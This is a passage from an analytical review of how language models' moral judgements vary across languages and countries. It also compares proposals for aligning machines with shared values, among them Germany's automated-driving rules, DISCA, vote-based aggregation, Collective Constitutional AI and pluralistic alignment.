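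That comparison changes the language of both the story and the reasoning, so Li and colleagues also had nine models read a story in one language and reason in the other. For the English conflicts, changing the language of the reasoning altered the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the story altered it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese conflicts were almost the same. Models were usually more lenient in Chinese, but the considerations that made them more or less severe had nearly the same order of importance in both languages. They seemed to apply similar priorities more leniently, rather than switch to a Chinese morality.

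The finding covers only one pair of languages, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese after the researchers told them to use English. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, so some of the leniency may come from shorter reasoning.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models' moral judgements in a language reflect the quality of institutions where it is spoken. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes differently from people who do not, and a model could pick this up from their language. Six models rated dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Their ratings varied more between languages when a dilemma hinted that institutions were working badly than when it concerned only private matters such as deceiving a friend. But the main comparison planned in advance,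 between hints and explicit statements, was not statistically significant. The differences between languages also matched the real quality of institutions only after the analysis left out Chinese. The idea remains plausible but has weak support so far.

### Stereotypes of countries

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested how well 20 models could describe a country's values directly. It asked them, in English, to recall a named country's norms on a topic, reason about whether people there would find it acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. It then compared the scores with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. The best model's scores correlated at 0.90 with the World Values Survey. Averaged over all models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

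The correlation of 0.90 reflects differences between topics as well as between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, so a model could achieve a fairly high correlation by rating theft worse than divorce and giving the same answers for every country. The regional gap is more informative because it suggests that the models' answers about what people generally condemn are closer to Western opinion.

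*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers had the models estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries, then compared the results with survey answers from more than 90,000 people. The models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. Some versions also overestimated overall moral concern among Americans, Canadians and Australians, and underestimated it among Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, a summary by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues for a 2026 conference, adds that the stereotypes were especially inaccurate for the Middle East.

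According to PsyPost, the likely explanation is that a model with little information about a culture relies on patterns from the texts that dominate its training, much as people stereotype groups they rarely meet. But the survey covered the same six values as Atari and colleagues' questionnaire, so the models may have missed differences in how readily people agree with statements, as well as in their values.

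Models can also make countries seem too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' descriptions of different countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. But models can exaggerate the differences between individuals. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites evidence that when a model plays a person with a particular background, the background changes its moral choices more than it changes those of real people, especially when the background is political. A Moroccan who mentions her nationality could therefore get an answer that ignores it or one that overstates how much it shapes her views.

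### Discrimination and the treatment of children

The clearest dispute about discrimination by models concerns nationality. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The model had to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues later added the option "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries they tested. When they removed the option, unequal preferences returned.

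As with the human answers to the Moral Machine, this does not prove that the forced choices were meaningless. The leaning would matter if someone used the model to rank patients or job applicants, where it could not declare a tie. But forced choices change easily with layout, so researchers would first have to find the same ranking of countries under several wordings.

In two of Powdthavee's dilemmas about favouring a relative over a better-qualified person, the ratings hardly differed between the nine languages, with a standard deviation of less than 0.05 on a five-point scale. Powdthavee suggests that this is because intuitions about nepotism are stable across cultures. Companies may instead have trained their models to give disapproving answers about it in every language. Human ratings of the same dilemmas would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could also give models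 the Gallup task of dividing money between a relative and a stranger, which people in 60 countries have already done.

There is much less evidence about children. Mohammadi and colleagues included one relevant topic, parents beating children. The best group of models missed a country's average opinion by 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.1 points on the survey's original ten-point scale. The weakest group missed by about 1.9 points. These errors measure how well a model predicts opinion in a country, not how it would advise a parent there. A model could correctly predict that most parents in a country approve of slapping and still advise against it because of the evidence of harm.

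None of these studies set out to test advice about the walk to school. A model could infer little about the local conditions from the language of the question, since a parent who asks in English may live in Ireland or South Africa, on a quiet lane or beside a main road. A good test would vary the traffic and the local norms separately and record which changed the advice. Researchers could also give models the American stories about a child left alone, to see whether the mother's reason for being away affects the models' estimates of the danger as it affected people's.

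## Proposals for building shared values into machines

Researchers can measure how much a model's answers differ from a country's without deciding whether anyone should reduce the difference, but developers have to decide, because a machine that drives or gives advice will follow somebody's values. Some people want machines to follow fixed rules taken from law. Others would adapt machines to each population's values, let the public vote on how machines behave, or have machines show where people disagree on moral questions.

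### Fixed rules from law and rights

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Most people would agree, since sparing humans over pets was the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, so a car cannot take into account that one of the people in its path is a child. This conflicts with public preferences, as Moral Machine visitors spared the young about three quarters of the time.

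Germany turned rule 7 and part of rule 9 into law in July 2021. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), a self-driving car must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh one life against another by characteristics such as age or sex. A manufacturer who programmed a car to match the Moral Machine results would break German law.

The best argument for such rules is that they protect people whom the majority would rather not save. The commission followed a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others because this would treat them as mere instruments. If that is right, an old man's claim to protection does not depend on how many people would prefer to save someone younger. Manufacturers also know in advance what fixed rules require, and courts can enforce them.

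The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission argued that nobody knows beforehand who will be in which group. Suppose that six people will be in an accident, five on one side of the road and one on the other, and that each is equally likely to be the one alone. Each person has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if cars always spare the larger group, and a 5 in 6 chance if they always spare the smaller one, so all six would choose the first policy. The commission compared that policy to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

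Yet the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the case might be different if everyone involved were already in danger, but its members could not agree. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds this part of the report confused. He notes that the 2021 law neither forbids weighing lives against each other nor requires a car to save as many people as possible, although surveys show strong public support for saving more people. A 2022 decree added only that a car must not put its passengers' lives ahead of other people's. Kirchmair thinks the German law is a poor model for other countries because it leaves this question open.

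The ban on considering age is more open to dispute than the ban on considering sex, because the commission's argument about risk might also justify sparing children. Everyone who is old was once young, so a person planning a whole life might accept more danger at 80 in return for less at 8. Most people never change sex, so no similar argument supports sparing women over men. However, people who are already old when the policy begins would get only the extra danger, and the commission's argument requires that programming lower everyone's risk equally. The commission also noted that no car in 2017 could reliably predict the results of a collision, which is a practical reason not to let one act on a guess about somebody's age.

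Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. This does not settle the disagreement between the public and the commission, because a primary consideration need not outweigh everything else, and the adult in the road also has a right to life. The Convention is more useful for machines that give advice. Article 19 requires governments to protect children from physical and mental violence by their parents, and the UN committee that monitors the Convention holds that this includes slapping. A language model that followed the committee's interpretation would not recommend slapping to any parent, even where it is common.

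The Convention is less helpful on the seven-year-old's walk to school. It requires governments to protect children, but also to respect parents who give guidance suited to a child's developing abilities, and it recognises a child's right to play. A developer could use these provisions to list the relevant considerations but not to settle the question.

Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which shows wide agreement among states but is weak evidence of agreement among people. Critics can object that governments ratified it without asking parents, and that many of those governments still let parents hit their children. Defenders can reply that a right that applied only where most people already respected it would not help the children who need it.

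### Matching each population

Fixed rules leave many questions open, and someone has to choose the answers. If a developer leaves that choice to the model's default, people in Morocco may get answers that fit Western Europe better. This is the best reason to match a machine to each population. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, proposes a cheap way to do it. The method, DISCA, leaves the model unchanged. It needs only survey data about the country and the model's score for each possible answer, so it could work for countries that cannot afford to train their own model.

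The researchers tested it on dilemmas from MultiTP, the written version of the Moral Machine. For each dilemma, DISCA works as follows:

1. The model reads the dilemma in the country's language, and the program records how strongly it favours one option over the other.
2. The model answers again as each of four personas. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people in the country, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. The researchers wrote them from World Values Survey data.
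3. The program averages the four personas' scores, and this average determines most of the adjustment.
4. The program looks for a slightly better score near the average. It counts a move away from any persona as worse than an equal move towards one is good. It searches twice, and the more the two results differ, the less of the change it keeps.
5. After the first 50 dilemmas, the program also pulls each score towards a running average of its earlier scores for that country.

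The caution in the fourth step comes from a simple statistical argument. Suppose that a country's true score differs from the model's default by d, and that n personas scatter around the true score with variance v. The best share of the suggested adjustment to apply is then

d² / (d² + v/n).

With d = 1 and four personas, the best share falls from 80 per cent when v = 1 to 50 per cent when v = 4. The more the personas disagree, the less weight the program should give their average. Nobody knows d in practice, so DISCA uses the agreement between its two searches as a rough substitute.

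The researchers tried DISCA on seven models and 20 countries. It reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by 10 to 24 per cent on six of the models, and by 3 per cent on the smallest. The distance fell most for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 0.454 to 0.346.

The caution in the fourth step contributed almost nothing to this improvement, and the fit became slightly better on all seven models when the researchers removed the step entirely. Most of the improvement came from the personas and the running average. The running average mixes dilemmas about age, sex, species and everything else, and by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas it supplies about 93 per cent of the score. A choice between a child and an old person then depends very little on either of them. This can still reduce the distance, because less extreme answers score better on the measure, even when they come from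 a coin toss.

The personas' nationality also mattered less than one would expect. Giving two of the models personas from the wrong country raised the distance by at most 0.003 for the smaller model and by about 0.02 for the larger. DISCA brings models closer to people's answers, but there is only weak evidence that it captures what is distinctive about each country.

DISCA is designed to match whatever the population prefers, and better personas would not solve this moral problem. Moral Machine visitors favoured executives over homeless people, so a model with a perfect score would have to do the same. In Germany, a car that used DISCA to choose between victims would break the law.

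The fourth step offers little protection to a minority. It penalises adjustments that move away from a persona but does not forbid them, and in just over half the dilemmas that the researchers checked, at least one persona ended up worse off by the program's own measure. The personas also differ only by age. If a religious minority included people of all ages, averaging within each age group would hide its views, and the program would not detect any disagreement that called for caution.

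DISCA's designers accept much of this. They say that agreement with a population does not show that its preference ought to govern a decision, and they warn against using the method for decisions about individuals in areas such as health care, education and hiring. They also recommend following a user's own stated preferences where possible, and suggest a limit on how badly any persona may fare. This reply is sensible, but it means that matching a population is safe only within limits based on something other than that population's preferences.

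### Voting over learned preferences

A vote might have more authority than a survey, because people know that they are making a decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for the public to decide dilemmas that nobody has seen before. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. A program estimated from each visitor's choices how much weight that person gave to features such as the age and number of the potential victims, then combined everyone's weights into a single set. A car would use these weights only when it could not avoid an accident and the law did not settle what to do. It would score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

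The case for basing machines' moral decisions on people's votes is that philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, and self-driving cars need rules before that debate ends. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the hope that one person's moral mistakes will cancel out another's. But this works only if people make different mistakes. If most people share a prejudice, adding more voters will make the result more precise without making it less prejudiced.

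*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that people may prefer an outcome for reasons unrelated to ethics. It also notes that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. Most people would approve of that omission, but it means the organisers had already decided, without a vote, that some preferences should not count.

Majorities can also contradict themselves, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a town must choose a policy for cars that will hit either one child or two adults. A car could spare the child, spare the greater number, or choose at random. The townspeople fall into three groups.

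| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Spare the child | Spare the greater number | Make no distinction |
| 35% | Spare the greater number | Make no distinction | Spare the child |
| 25% | Make no distinction | Spare the child | Spare the greater number |

Whichever of the three policies the town adopts, a majority would prefer another. In pairwise votes, sparing the child beats sparing the greater number by 65 per cent to 35, sparing the greater number beats making no distinction by 75 to 25, and making no distinction beats sparing the child by 60 to 40.

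The person who decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the town first votes between sparing the child and sparing the greater number, sparing the child wins but then loses to making no distinction. If the town first votes between sparing the greater number and making no distinction, sparing the child wins in the end. This happens even though every voter has consistent preferences and votes honestly.

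Noothigattu and colleagues' method gives every option a single score, so its rankings cannot form a cycle. This makes the car's choices consistent but hides the conflict. If each voter in the town gave 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, the average scores would be 1.10 for saving the greater number, 1.05 for sparing the child and 0.85 for making no distinction. Saving the greater number would win, although 65 per cent of voters would rather spare the child.

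Nobody knows whether real people's rankings form such a cycle. They could not if everyone considered sparing the greater number at least an acceptable second choice, which may be true in many places. The Moral Machine data cannot show whether this is so, because visitors could not choose "make no distinction".

### Minorities and averages

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a different problem with averaging people's weights. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with the members of each group agreeing among themselves. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the groups disagree more often as the angle between the arrows widens.

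Suppose the minority is 30 per cent of the population and the arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas. The averaged arrow then lies about 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority gets its way in 23/90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. This percentage falls as the groups disagree more. If the angle widens to 150 degrees, the averaged arrow lies 19 degrees from the majority's, and the minority gets its way in 13 per cent of the disputed cases.

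Averaging people's views works even less well if they exaggerate to influence the result. Feffer and colleagues showed that there is then sometimes no stable outcome, and that whenever there is one, the majority wins every disputed case. An alternative is to pick one voter at random for each dilemma and do what that person would want. A 30 per cent minority would then win 30 per cent of disputed cases, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. But few people would accept a car whose choice of victim depended on a randomly selected stranger's opinion.

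### Asking the public to write the rules

People can also vote on general principles instead of individual cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275, and trained a model on the most widely supported ones. They compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own list of principles, or constitution.

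To avoid simple majority rule, they first sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 90 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B support a statement, it has 77 per cent support overall but a consensus score of only 0.45. A statement with 75 per cent support in each group has slightly less support overall but would rank higher, because its score is 0.56.

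The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed roughly 85 per cent support in each group if both supported it equally. This threshold makes the process closer to giving each group a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. A veto does not always help minorities. If everyone in group A but only 60 per cent of group B wanted a rule protecting an unpopular religion, the score would be 0.60 and the rule would fail.

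The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other across nine social dimensions, including age, and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. These results are good evidence that public involvement need not make a model worse, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's wishes. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet examined how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

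Anthropic's partners asked only Americans who had already heard of generative AI. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a wider group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, although about a third lived in the United States and everyone had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

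OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its staff decided which to adopt, so participants had only an advisory role. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI had reasons to keep the final decision, since someone judging one answer at a time may not consider the effects of giving similar answers to millions of people. The average agreement of 80 per cent also cannot show whether people in Kenya and Japan disagreed with the document about the same things.

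### Keeping disagreement visible

Every proposal so far produces one answer for a whole population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could preserve disagreement instead. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

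A parent who asks whether a seven-year-old may walk to school alone would get a different answer from each of these models. The first would explain why many Finnish parents would say yes and many Irish parents would hesitate. The second would answer as a Finnish parent might, if asked to. If 60 per cent of parents in a country would allow the walk, the third would answer yes in 60 per cent of conversations and no in the rest.

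This approach makes the most sense where people disagree after careful thought and a machine only has to advise. It shows parents reasons that their neighbours might not mention and leaves the decision to them. It also avoids the majority cycle, because nobody has to choose a single winner.

The three versions are not equally attractive, however. A distributional model is useful for predicting survey results but poorly suited to giving advice. In a country where 70 per cent of parents approve of slapping, it would recommend slapping to 70 per cent of those who asked. A distributional car would spare the child in some accidents and the old person in others, for no reason that either family could accept. Even an Overton model needs someone to decide which answers are reasonable. If its developer excludes slapping because of the evidence of harm, the developer is again imposing a fixed rule,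 although a defender can fairly say that this rule decides much less than a single answer to every question would.

Sorensen and colleagues reported evidence that the usual training to make models helpful and safe can narrow the range of their answers, so that those answers reflect the spread of human opinion less well. Steering a model towards a country's values can also fail. In the DISCA experiments, describing a country's values to Phi-4 hardly changed the distance between its answers and people's (0.452, compared with 0.454 without the description). Having it answer as several personas reduced the distance to 0.364.

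On a separate test of social norms in 17 countries, DISCA raised one model's accuracy only from 55 to 58 per cent. Averaging the personas' answers worked better than DISCA at reproducing the full spread of a country's answers to 560 survey questions. A method that finds a population's typical choice may not show well how much its members disagree.

### What developers have published

The largest developers combine several of these ideas. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to make models useful, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. Its chain of command put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users. Within these limits, a model was to follow a user's instructions and consider the intent behind them.

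This proposal's approach to cultural difference is closest to a steerable model. A Moroccan mother who explains her family's values should get an answer that takes them into account, whatever the average Moroccan thinks. That avoids the worst stereotypes but does less for people who say nothing about themselves, because they still get the default. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 study that no single default will suit everyone, and raised the possibility of offering several.

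Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. It also lists fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. This approach resembles the Collective Constitutional AI project's search for consensus across groups, although Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution.

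Both companies set some rules to protect children regardless of what users or majorities want. They forbid their models to produce sexual content involving minors, no matter who asks. OpenAI has also published principles for users under 18 that put teenagers' safety first and encourage them to seek help offline. The ban on sexual content probably has wide support, judging by Jiang and colleagues' survey of online harms. People are more likely to dispute the principles for teenagers, because societies disagree about how much independence a 15-year-old should have.

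OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company will keep revising in response to experience and public feedback. This lets the company correct mistakes, but it is also the main difference from the German law. A company can change its principles much more easily than a parliament can change a statute, and people who dislike the change cannot vote the company out.

### Where the proposals disagree

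The deepest disagreement is about whether people's preferences have any authority. The German commission holds that the popularity of sparing the young is no reason to do it. Noothigattu and colleagues think that popular opinion is the best guide available when experts disagree. Public preferences seem to deserve weight when a society has to share out a risk and several policies are defensible, as with the number of people a car should save. They deserve much less when the question is whether some people matter less than others, because homeless people need protection from voters who would rather save executives.

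The proposals also define the public differently. German voters elected the parliament that passed the 2021 law, but the same car may be sold in Japan, where voters had no say in that law. DISCA treats each country as a public, Huang and colleagues chose American adults, and OpenAI chose people who could read English. The choice can change the results, because a religious group may be a majority in its region, a minority in its country and a tiny fraction of a company's users. Children are a particular problem, since the World Values Survey and the American project asked only adults. If a procedure excludes children, those who might be slapped have no vote on slapping, even when every participant's vote counts equally.

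That is a strong reason to have some protections that no majority can override, but the proposals differ on which ones to include. The German law protects people from being ranked by personal characteristics in an accident, which most Moral Machine visitors were willing to do. The Convention protects children from violence at home, which many parents think they are entitled to use. The developers' absolute ban on sexual content involving minors is narrower and much less controversial. A short list of protections is easier to defend in every country, but it leaves more people dependent on the views of the majority around them.
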